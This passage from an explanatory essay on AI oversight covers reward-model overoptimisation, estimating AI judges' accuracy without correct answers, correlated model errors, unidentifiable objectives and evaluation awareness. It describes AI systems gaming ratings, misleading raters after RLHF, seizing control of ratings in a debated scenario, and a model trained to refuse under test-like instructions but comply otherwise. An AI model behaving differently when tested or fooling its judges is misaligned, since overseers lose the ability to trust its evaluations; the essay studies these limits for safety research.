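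According to Neth, maximising the score must eventually do harm if something the score ignores is currently above its minimum and every possible state in which that thing is at its minimum is worse than the present one. He thinks this is often true. For example, a university department that judged research only by the number of papers could benefit for a while from increasing that number, but if the papers became entirely insignificant, no quantity of them would make up for it.

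The result shows only where optimisation ends up, not when the harm begins. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop when true value starts to fall and look for a better score, which requires someone to notice the fall, even if they can't measure its size. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this turning point in advance, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They also regard severe failure as the plausible default under strong optimisation.

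The case for caution is stronger than the case for that default. Gao and colleagues could predict the turning point only because they had a gold score, which supports the first claim by Maier and colleagues when developers lack one. But the mathematical results allow both good and bad outcomes, depending on how heavy the errors' tails are and how the errors relate to V. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider it an open question how common heavy tails are in real applications.

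### The dispute over biased ratings

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with comments, discusses Yudkowsky's claim that perfectly maximising human ratings would be fatal. One participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would cause a catastrophe rather than just some lost value. The other replies that a small error would be fine, but human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. In this view, a reward model can be imprecise but must be "approximately-correct everywhere", because optimisation will find the places where it isn't.

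The questioner suggests that enough examples could achieve this. Suppose an AI system learns about happiness from a trillion examples, including picnics, work on absorbing projects and camping trips that people hated. Its concept of happiness might then differ from the human one only in unimportant ways. For the questioner, a preference for people who exist as computer simulations would be an unimportant difference, but filling the world with figures that acted happy and felt nothing would be horrifying.

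Requiring a reward model to be accurate everywhere is stricter than necessary, although the bound on regret supports it. The model can badly underrate most outputs without causing harm, as long as it scores at least one very good output correctly and never greatly overrates a poor one. The second participant acknowledges part of this, noting that errors may matter less where both the score and the true value are very low.

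The cases that the trillion examples cover matter more than their number. In the payroll program, no number of correct payslips from the large depots would show what the small depot's staff are paid. Examples also help only if their labels are right.

The second participant also objects that a system can understand happiness without aiming for it. When ratings and happiness conflict in training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so training favours a system that aims for ratings. The questioner answers that training would also punish obvious abuses, such as seizing the raters and forcing them to approve, and that a system might learn to avoid harming people before it knew much about how the ratings worked. The second participant replies that a capable system could avoid such acts in a simulation because the real raters would disapprove, then commit them outside it, where it could control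 the ratings. In the end, the questioner finds the argument plausible but not convincing, partly because GPT-4 had made him less confident in predictions about what advanced AI must be like.

A commenter below the dialogue rejects the claim that a score must be accurate everywhere. The commenter and a colleague have proved that if a score is V plus an independent error, and V has the heavier tail, then selecting ever harder for the score increases V without limit. Another commenter objects that real errors aren't independent of V, and that a reward model may match V on familiar outputs more or less by coincidence and have almost nothing to do with it elsewhere. The first commenter accepts that independence is a very strong assumption, but thinks the match isn't a coincidence, because the reward model has learned from real features of the data.

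The two commenters disagree about unfamiliar outputs, and developers can make some of these familiar by asking for new comparisons as the system changes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. The new comparisons would cover the outputs that the system currently favours, where overrated outputs are concentrated, but raters who shared a blind spot would still overrate them.

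## Measuring error when the correct answers are missing

Developers who have no gold score like Gao and colleagues' seem to need correct answers to measure the error in their judgements. But if they had a correct answer for every case, they would train on those answers and not need the judgements.

Scoring models against imperfect labels doesn't remove this circularity. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 payroll repairs as sound or faulty, and 85% of the labels are correct. One model has learned to reproduce the labels exactly, including the mistakes, so it scores 100%. Another judges 95% of the repairs correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. It matches a label when both are right (0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75% of the time) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%), so it scores 81.5%.

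| Model | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 85% | 100% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 95% | 81.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 85% |

A developer who picked the highest score would pick the least accurate model.

A developer who knew that 85% of the labels were correct, and that the model's mistakes were independent of the labels' mistakes, could calculate the model's true accuracy by subtracting 0.15 from its score and dividing by 0.7. This gives 95% for the second model. For the copier it gives 121%, which is impossible, so the copier's mistakes cannot be independent of those in the labels. Without the assumption of independence, a score of 81.5% is consistent with any true accuracy from 66.5% to 96.5%. The true accuracy is lowest if the model repeats every mistake in the labels and adds more of its own, and highest if it repeats none of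 them.

Ratings are only a proxy for what people want, but some alignment researchers hope that noise in them could help. If a model has already learned a good concept of human values from ordinary text, using that concept to predict ratings might be easier than learning how the raters behave. The ratings would have to be accurate enough for the model to learn to use the right concept, but too noisy for it to learn the raters' habits, and that level of noise may not exist. Developers also couldn't confirm success from the ratings, since a model that copied the raters perfectly would score at least as well.

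*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI judges, language models that assess other models' work, on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. On those 39, a judge that matches the "ground truth" is therefore agreeing with another model. All the agents and judges also came from one model family, so they may share mistakes.

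### Testing an instrument without a trusted one

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described the same difficulty in his study of early searches for gravitational waves. From 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported signals from large aluminium bars, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To judge whether a detector worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves for it to find, and to learn that, they needed a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress and argued that experiments alone could not settle the dispute.

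Physicists partly got around this problem by feeding artificial pulses of known energy into the bars and checking how well each method of analysis found them. Weber's method did worse than his critics', but he could reply that real waves might have a different shape. The philosopher Allan Franklin regards the pulses as good evidence against Weber, while Collins points out that they are informative only to the extent that they resemble real waves. Experiments with gold reward models or held-back answers similarly depend on how closely their cases resemble those where nobody knows the answer.

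The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a more successful case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter has to know the temperature, which requires a thermometer. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault got round this by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

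Regnault's test could provide evidence against mercury thermometers but could not prove that air thermometers were accurate, since they might all have shared an error. In Chang's account, scientists made progress by using imperfect instruments to build better ones, which they then used to correct the originals. Regnault had an advantage over developers who train an AI system on judgements, because nobody was optimising the air to give a particular reading.

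### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With strong enough assumptions, agreement between judges can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose three judges decide whether repairs are sound. Suppose also that half the repairs are sound, each judge is equally accurate on sound and faulty repairs, and the judges' mistakes are independent.

Let a₁ be the first judge's accuracy and g₁₂ the share of repairs on which the first two judges agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

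g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 measures how far a judge is above chance. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that include the first judge, then dividing by the equation for the other two judges, leaves only the first judge's accuracy:

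(2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1) = (2a₁ − 1)²

If the three pairs of judges agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of repairs, the left-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first judge's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two, and none of these estimates requires knowing a correct answer.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first judge right only 10% of the time. Judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three, so the developer has to assume that its judges are right more often than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail when a system has learned to mislead its judges. In one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters did worse than chance after RLHF.

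The assumption about sound and faulty repairs matters too. If 90% of the repairs were sound and all three judges approved everything, they would agree every time. The formula would then give their accuracy as 100%, when it was actually 90%.

### When the judges share mistakes

Now suppose that all three judges give the same wrong answer on 20% of the repairs, perhaps because none of them has heard of the small depot. On the other 80%, they are as accurate as before and make independent mistakes. The agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%, and the formula estimates the first judge's accuracy at 91%, although it is actually 72%.

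The judges would also have agreed exactly as often if the 20% had been easy repairs that they all judged correctly:

| Judge | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if the shared answers are wrong | True accuracy if the shared answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Second | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Third | 78% | 56% | 76% |

Even an unlimited number of verdicts can't show which of the last two columns is correct, because the judges give the same pattern of verdicts in both. Statisticians describe this by saying that the accuracies are not identifiable. Several related safety tests that all give a reassuring result can mislead in the same way.

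A fourth judge may help to reveal the problem. Suppose this judge shares the blind spot and is right about 60% of the other repairs. The developer can now estimate the first judge's accuracy using each of the three pairs of other judges, which gives 91%, 90% and 88%. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the three estimates would be equal, so the difference suggests that they are not. But chance could hide such a small difference in a modest sample, and there would be no difference if all four judges were equally accurate on the other repairs. All three estimates are also far above the true 72%.

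### What can replace independence

Researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without correct answers from other kinds of information. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, show that even a single judge is enough if the developer knows how common each correct answer is. For example, suppose 75% of repairs are sound and a judge calls 35% of them faulty. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds, that accuracy must be:

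(0.75 − 0.35) / (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 80%

In a simulation of a judge with a true accuracy of 75%, the formula gave estimates of 66% from 100 cases, 81% from 250 and 76.5% from 500.

The formula fails when half of the repairs are sound, because a judge would then call half of them faulty whatever its accuracy. It can also mislead when a judge is more accurate on faulty repairs than on sound ones, or the reverse. If a quarter of the repairs are faulty, a judge who catches all of those but also rejects some sound ones could call 35% faulty and be right 90% of the time. A judge who picks 35% at random to call faulty would be right 57.5% of the time.

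Donmez and colleagues have in mind tasks such as medical diagnosis, where public records show how common a disease is. Their assumption that this rate is known is harder to meet for AI oversight. The corresponding rate there is the agent's success rate, the share of its repairs that are sound, which is usually what the developer wanted the judge to measure.

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) drop the assumption that judges make mistakes independently. They write an equation for the agreement rate of every group of two or more judges. The unknowns are each judge's error rate and the rate at which each group is wrong together. Four judges give 11 equations and 15 unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method selects the one in which mistakes are as close to independent as possible.

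One test of the new method used four programs that decide whether a phrase names, for example, a city or a river. Each program used different evidence, such as the spelling of the phrase or the verbs that occur with it. The test covered 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled examples each, and the labels were used only to check the estimates. Assuming that three of the programs made errors independently gave estimated error rates that were off by an average of 2.82 percentage points. The new method, using all four programs, was off by an average of 0.49 points, or 0.82 points with 50 examples per category.

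Although their designers had tried to make these programs independent, two of them were wrong together, on average, roughly nine times as often as independence would predict. The method still worked well, so it can tolerate some dependence. It was less accurate on the task of matching brain scans to passages of a novel, where its estimates were off by an average of 4.36 points with eight programs and 10.97 points with four.

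The method would not correct the developer's estimate in the example of three judges with a shared blind spot. Fully independent mistakes can explain those agreement rates exactly, so the method would choose that explanation and again estimate the first judge's accuracy at 91%. Choosing the explanation in which the judges' mistakes are least dependent works well when judges use different evidence, but poorly when they have learned from the same sources.

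Steinhardt and Liang (2016) point out in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* that some assumption is unavoidable, because without one the correct answers could be anything. Their method assumes three sources of evidence that are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Under that assumption, it works for questions with more than two possible answers and for cases very different from the model's training data.

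Two sources are not enough in general. If two judges agree on 74% of two-way questions, for example, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. Even with three sources, the method can't detect a change in what the answers mean. If a model learns to recognise the digits 0 and 1 and someone then swaps the definitions, the images still look the same. Steinhardt and Liang therefore estimate the error under the most favourable matching of labels to groups. A developer needs outside information to know that this matching is correct.

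They also consider cases that are hard for every source at once, such as an unusually written 4 that might mislead all three. They therefore require the sources to be independent only among 4s written in the same way, but the sources' outputs must then contain enough detail to tell one kind of 4 from another. In the payroll example, the judges' verdicts would have to differ in some way between the small depot and the others, which is unlikely if the judges don't know the depot exists.

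### How often language models share mistakes

The case for using several AI judges is weaker if they make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models and measured how similar their mistakes were, using only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

| Set of answers | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
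|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes than other models did. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed.

More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had earlier found one question to which all 37 models tested gave the same answer, which the key marked wrong. That key may also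 have been wrong. Without it, the models' agreement would have made the question look like one of the easiest in the set.

Correlated mistakes make error rates harder to estimate, but they don't always make the answers worse. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time and share every mistake are both wrong on 5% of cases, compared with 9% for two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Replacing the first pair with the second would therefore make the answers worse, although it would be easier to estimate how often the judges were wrong.

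A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time.

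For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer. But a developer without an answer key would not know which model to believe, and would need other evidence even to choose the best single model.

Shared mistakes also distort AI judges' scores. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company or design and used its answers as the answer key for scoring the others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The judges underrated more accurate models, which lost marks for correct answers that the judge had missed.

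### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement among judges can prove that some of them are wrong, although judges who all agree may also be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this to build an alarm that doesn't need the correct answers or assume that the judges are independent. Developers first choose a minimum accuracy for the judges. The alarm goes off if no possible set of correct answers would let all the judges meet that minimum.

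If two judges disagree about 30 repairs out of 100, at least one of them is wrong each time, so they must have made at least 30 mistakes between them. They can't both be right 90% of the time, because that would allow only 20 mistakes. This check has no false positives, provided the questions have correct answers, but it doesn't show which judge is at fault.

The alarm can miss serious errors. In the example with the shared blind spot, the three judges' true accuracies were 72%, 64% and 56%. An alarm set at 80% would not go off, because three judges who were all more than 80% accurate could have given the same verdicts. If judges agree about everything, no alarm of this kind can go off, however often they are wrong.

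In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel, GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing A, B or a tie. According to the paper, no answer key would make both judges right more than half the time on each of the three verdicts. However, the published counts do allow such a key. If the correct verdicts were five wins for A, fifteen for B and five ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 100%, 67% and 100% of them respectively, and the benchmark's creators on 60%, 100% and 60%. The reasoning behind raising an alarm when no such key exists is sound, but this case should not have triggered one.

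Developers can also treat a proposed answer key as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only after they add the key, then either the key or one of the judges is less accurate than required, but developers can't tell which by logic alone.

### Separating quality from bias

When a judge consistently favours some feature of an answer, such as its length, developers may try to estimate this bias from the judge's own verdicts and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can't estimate it from comparisons between fixed answers.

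In the Bradley–Terry model used here, each answer's score is the sum of its real quality and a bonus for elaboration. Suppose an elaborate answer has a score of 2.5. Its quality could be 1 with a bonus of 1.5, or 2.5 with no bonus. If the developer moves 1.5 points from bonus to quality for every elaborate answer, the scores and the predicted result of every comparison stay the same. In 48 sets of verdicts from real AI judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how to divide the score between quality and bonus.

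The usual correction assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues tested it on sets of 30 answers, where they made this assumption true by combining correct and incorrect statements with or without empty elaboration. The task was to find the five best answers. The correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of these answers found for five cheap and fairly competent judges. It made no difference for the most capable judges, which didn't show the bias.

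The same correction does harm when better answers do tend to be more elaborate, because it discounts some of their quality. In the researchers' tests, the harm began once the correlation between quality and elaboration reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a task is above or below that threshold.

Developers can get the missing information by presenting the same content in two ways. Since the quality is the same, any preference between the versions must be bias. When Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, it chose the more elaborate version every time. The payroll company could give reviewers the same code with a cautious summary and a confident one. This would measure the effect of the summary's tone, but not of a flaw that nobody has thought to vary.

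### How far an AI judge can replace correct labels

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluation methods treat AI judges' verdicts as ground truth or apply informal corrections, such as asking the judge the same question in several ways. The paper's estimate instead accounts for how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones.

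Suppose a judge passes 72% of an agent's repairs. If it passes 90% of sound repairs and 30% of faulty ones, then 70% of the repairs are sound, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If it still passes 90% of sound repairs but passes 50% of faulty ones, only 55% are sound. The developer needs some trusted evidence about the judge to choose between these figures.

A judge can agree with the correct labels on most items and still rank models wrongly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge whose verdicts are right 95% of the time can overrate one model by 5 percentage points and underrate another by 5. Its ranking of two models is therefore certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to guarantee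 the right ranking.

Scoring stronger models by how often they agree with a weaker judge can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84% of two-way questions correctly, and some better models are right wherever the judge is right. A model with 90% accuracy agrees with the judge on 94% of questions, because both are right on 84% and both are wrong on 10%. A model with 95% accuracy agrees with it on only 89%, and a perfect model on 84%.

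Developers can remove this bias with a small random sample of correct labels. Suppose an AI judge passes 82% of 10,000 repairs, and experts thoroughly check another 400. The experts find that 74% of the 400 are sound, while the judge passes 84% of them. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 10 points from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 72% for the 10,000 repairs.

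The judge's verdicts make the estimate more precise, but often not by much. If the judge wrongly passed 12% of the 400 repairs and wrongly rejected 2%, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 points using the experts' 400 labels alone. The 10,000 verdicts therefore improve precision about as much as 170 extra expert labels would.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts. With the best correction, a sample of correct labels gives as precise an estimate as a sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large would give without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most one half, so this factor is at most two.

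The ceiling is easier to understand when the judge and the model are equally accurate. If they are rarely wrong about the same question, about half of their disagreements are the judge's mistakes, so a disagreement is little help in telling which of them is wrong. With two-way questions, 90% accuracy for each and independent mistakes, 1,000 correct labels are as useful as about 1,640 would be without the judge. A judge that was right 98% of the time could help far more with a model that was right 70% of the time, making 1,000 labels as useful as about 11,000.

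In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit is therefore most restrictive for a new model that may be better than any available judge. It is less restrictive where checking an answer is easier than producing one, because the judge may then be right more often than the model.

### What a small trusted sample buys

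A small set of correct labels solves part of the problem, because measuring an error rate takes far fewer labels than training does. The 400 expert checks were enough to measure a success rate to within about 4 percentage points, but Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when they were trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer may therefore have enough correct answers to evaluate a judge but too few to train a replacement.

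An even smaller sample can help with narrower decisions. Xu and colleagues used trusted labels to decide whether the correction for elaboration would improve a particular judge's results on a particular task. With at least ten labels, their test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions. Those decisions reused a limited number of cases, so the researchers claim only that the error rate is probably no higher than 6%.

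Some methods rely on a trusted model instead of trusted labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker model to correct the confidence of a stronger one. The method assumes that the weaker model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

In an example from Kong and colleagues, the strong model gives half of a set of investments a 10% chance of doubling in value and the other half a 70% chance, for an average of 40%. The weak model gives every investment a 50% chance. If the weak model is calibrated, half of the investments will double, so the strong model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction raises the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible only when, as here, the two models can't both be calibrated.

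On three families of models with about 8 billion parameters, the method reduced a standard measure of calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks. Correct answers are still needed at some point, because if the weak model's 50% is wrong, the correction may move the strong model's forecasts away from the truth. Kong and colleagues suggest checking the weak model on a small labelled set where one is available.

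A trusted sample covers only the kind of cases it was drawn from. If one repair in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. Experts could look for such flaws by choosing unusual cases, but they would have to correct for that choice when estimating how common the flaws are. Training the agent further changes which repairs it writes, so the judge's bias may no longer be 10 points, and the experts will need a new sample to find out.

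The experts' checks of the 400 sampled repairs also have to be accurate. If the experts make the same error about the small depot as the AI judge, the corrected estimate will include it.

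## What good behaviour in tests shows about a system's objective

Even if every judgement were correct, including the experts' verdicts on the small depot, the developers would know only how well the agent had behaved in the cases they examined. To predict its behaviour in other cases, they would also need to know something about its learned objective. An agent that favours correct pay will probably look for lost hours at a newly opened depot, whereas one that favours passing the checks will look only if a check covers that depot.

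Like the accuracy of judges with a shared blind spot, an objective may not be identifiable, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour.

### Different objectives, same behaviour

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions fit an unlimited amount of a given kind of data. A reward function here gives a number to each step, which consists of a situation, an action and the next situation. The best behaviour has the highest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1.

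Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent loses 1 point for making a repair and gains 10 for submitting it. The discounted total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Another reward function gives 17 points for making the repair and deducts 10 for submitting it, so the total is still 17 − 0.9 × 10 = 8.

The second function is the first modified by potential shaping, a standard method that assigns a value Φ to each situation and adds γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to every reward. In this example, Φ is 20 once the agent has made the repair and 0 otherwise. After discounting, the amount added when the agent enters a situation cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so the method never changes which behaviour is best, even in a new environment.

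Other differences matter once circumstances change. Suppose an agent can leave a fault alone, for a reward of 0, or attempt a repair that either works or crashes the program. Objective A gives 10 points for a working repair and -4 for a crash. Objective B swaps these two rewards.

| Share of attempts that work | Average reward for trying, objective A | Average reward for trying, objective B |
|---|---|---|
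| 50% (training) | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −2.6 |
| 10% | −2.6 | 8.6 |

An agent with either objective attempts every repair in training, so no amount of observation there would show which objective it has. An agent with objective B will stop attempting repairs if better tools raise the success rate to 90%. If the success rate falls to 10% on an unfamiliar program, it will keep attempting them and crash the program nine times in ten.

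Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be almost complete. If an action's outcomes have different odds in training and in use, then for any given value, some reward function fits the best behaviour in training perfectly and gives the action that value in use. The proof doesn't show that training tends to produce such reward functions. Developers also learn little from good behaviour about situations that an agent avoids. If it never deletes the log, they can infer only that it doesn't value the consequences enough to make deletion worthwhile.

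Different observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Offering the agent a choice between a repair that is certain to work and a certain crash would distinguish objective A from objective B. Developers who want to learn a person's reward function can also ask that person to compare episodes. If raters compare every possible pair of episodes, however short, and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference in reward between two episodes is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit such a formula exactly.

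### Preferences and flaws in planning

To infer an objective from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce the observed behaviour.

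Although they write about people, the same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose an agent corrects wrong payslips at the large depots but leaves them alone at the small one. If leaving a payslip alone earns 0, all four pairs in the table predict exactly this:

| Planner | Reward for a correction at a large depot | Reward for a correction at the small depot |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | +1 | −1 |
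| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | +1 |
| Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the highest reward but overlooks the small depot | +1 | +1 |

In the first row, the agent prefers to leave the small depot's staff underpaid, while in the last it wants to pay everyone correctly but makes a mistake. Telling the agent about the depot would rule out some of these explanations, but others would then fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is consistent with any behaviour, in however many situations, given a suitable planner.

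Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reliably identify what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The first three pairs are all very simple, because a few extra instructions can construct them from a list of what the agent does. A program for the last pair also has to describe a particular blind spot. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always chooses badly. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

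People can infer each other's preferences because they share assumptions about what a reasonable person might want and which mistakes are common. Developers can make similar assumptions about an AI system, but they can't derive those assumptions from its behaviour alone.

If developers knew what an agent would do in every situation, they could predict its behaviour without knowing which pair was correct. But the difference between the pairs matters when they change the agent. Making it more capable should help correct the underpayment at the small depot if the agent overlooked it, but not if the agent prefers to leave the staff there underpaid.

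### A theorem about passing tests

Developers never see an agent in every situation, and tests may differ from ordinary use in ways that the agent can detect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a theorem about this. It uses three definitions:

- **Evaluation regime (E):** a finite testing procedure, with the set of interactions it can observe.
- **Alignment hypothesis (θ):** a full account of how a system would behave in every possible interaction.
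- **Evaluation signal (Z):** any information available to the system that is correlated with the testing procedure. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal, whether or not it has any concept of a test.

The theorem then makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in the interactions that the tests cover.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
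3. At least two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluator does and how the system responds. Both hypotheses predict the same responses, so each possible record has the same probability under both.

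Most of the conclusion follows from the third assumption, and the proof doesn't need the second. Two systems that ignored every sign of being tested would be just as hard to tell apart if they behaved alike in the tested cases. To that extent, the theorem restates the familiar point that a finite sample doesn't establish what happens in untested cases.

Evaluation awareness adds a different problem. Developers can use a random sample of real use to estimate how common failures are in the cases they haven't seen, and a larger sample improves the estimate. But if every test carries a signal that is absent in real use, running more tests provides no direct evidence about how the system behaves without that signal.

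Santos-Grueiro also shows that the frequency of any action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2 × I), where I is the mutual information between the setting (test or use) and everything the system observes. I measures how well the system could tell the two settings apart. When tests and use are equally common, I ranges from 0, if the system can only guess, to 0.69, if it can always tell. If the best available clue is right 60% of the time, I is 0.020, and the frequencies can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

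The limit gives developers a good reason to make tests realistic, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. Even if the value of I were only one in a million, the limit would allow a difference of 0.14 percentage points, or 1,400 extra failures in a million uses.

### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid without touching lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One version of the robot avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path only where there are many guardrails, and a risky shortcut where there are few. He simulated each version for 100,000 episodes in the tests and another 100,000 in ordinary use, where half the layouts had no guardrails. In the tests, the first version failed in 0.009% of episodes and the second in 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed in 0.024% and the second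 in 48.4%.

He also trained a real language model, the small Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently in tests. From about 1,500 examples, it learned to answer with a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when they described ordinary use. On new requests, it gave the intended label every time under both sets of instructions. An evaluator who always used the evaluation instructions would have seen only the "refuse" label.

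Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The model gave the intended label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two-thirds.

| Meaning of the reworded instructions | Refuse | Comply | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Ordinary use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

He interprets this drop as further evidence that tests reveal little about what a model has learned. The drop also suggests that this model had learned to react to particular words, not to the idea of being tested, since it refused about a third of the time in either setting. The training examples spelled out both behaviours, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to switch between them, but not that rewarding good behaviour alone would teach it to do so.

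Santos-Grueiro calls tests indispensable for assessing capabilities and accepts benchmarks as valid estimates of performance under the conditions they cover. He objects to treating a pass as proof of how a system behaves under all conditions, though he does not claim that a system that passes is deceptive. He proposes adding evidence from the system's internal activity.

### How often models recognise tests

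*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways researchers detect evaluation awareness: asking the model whether an interaction was a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and reading its internal activity.

These methods can give opposite impressions of the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the newer model spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, a fall in such remarks could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it no longer says so. Asking afterwards has a weakness too, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task.

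*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal signals that a prompt is a test with written remarks about being tested in six openly available models. In every model, a simple measurement of internal activity ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random message from a real user more than 70% of the time. The models mentioned a test, even ambiguously, in at most 6.1% of their answers. The internal signal very poorly predicted which prompts led to such remarks, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than that from a randomly chosen internal measurement.

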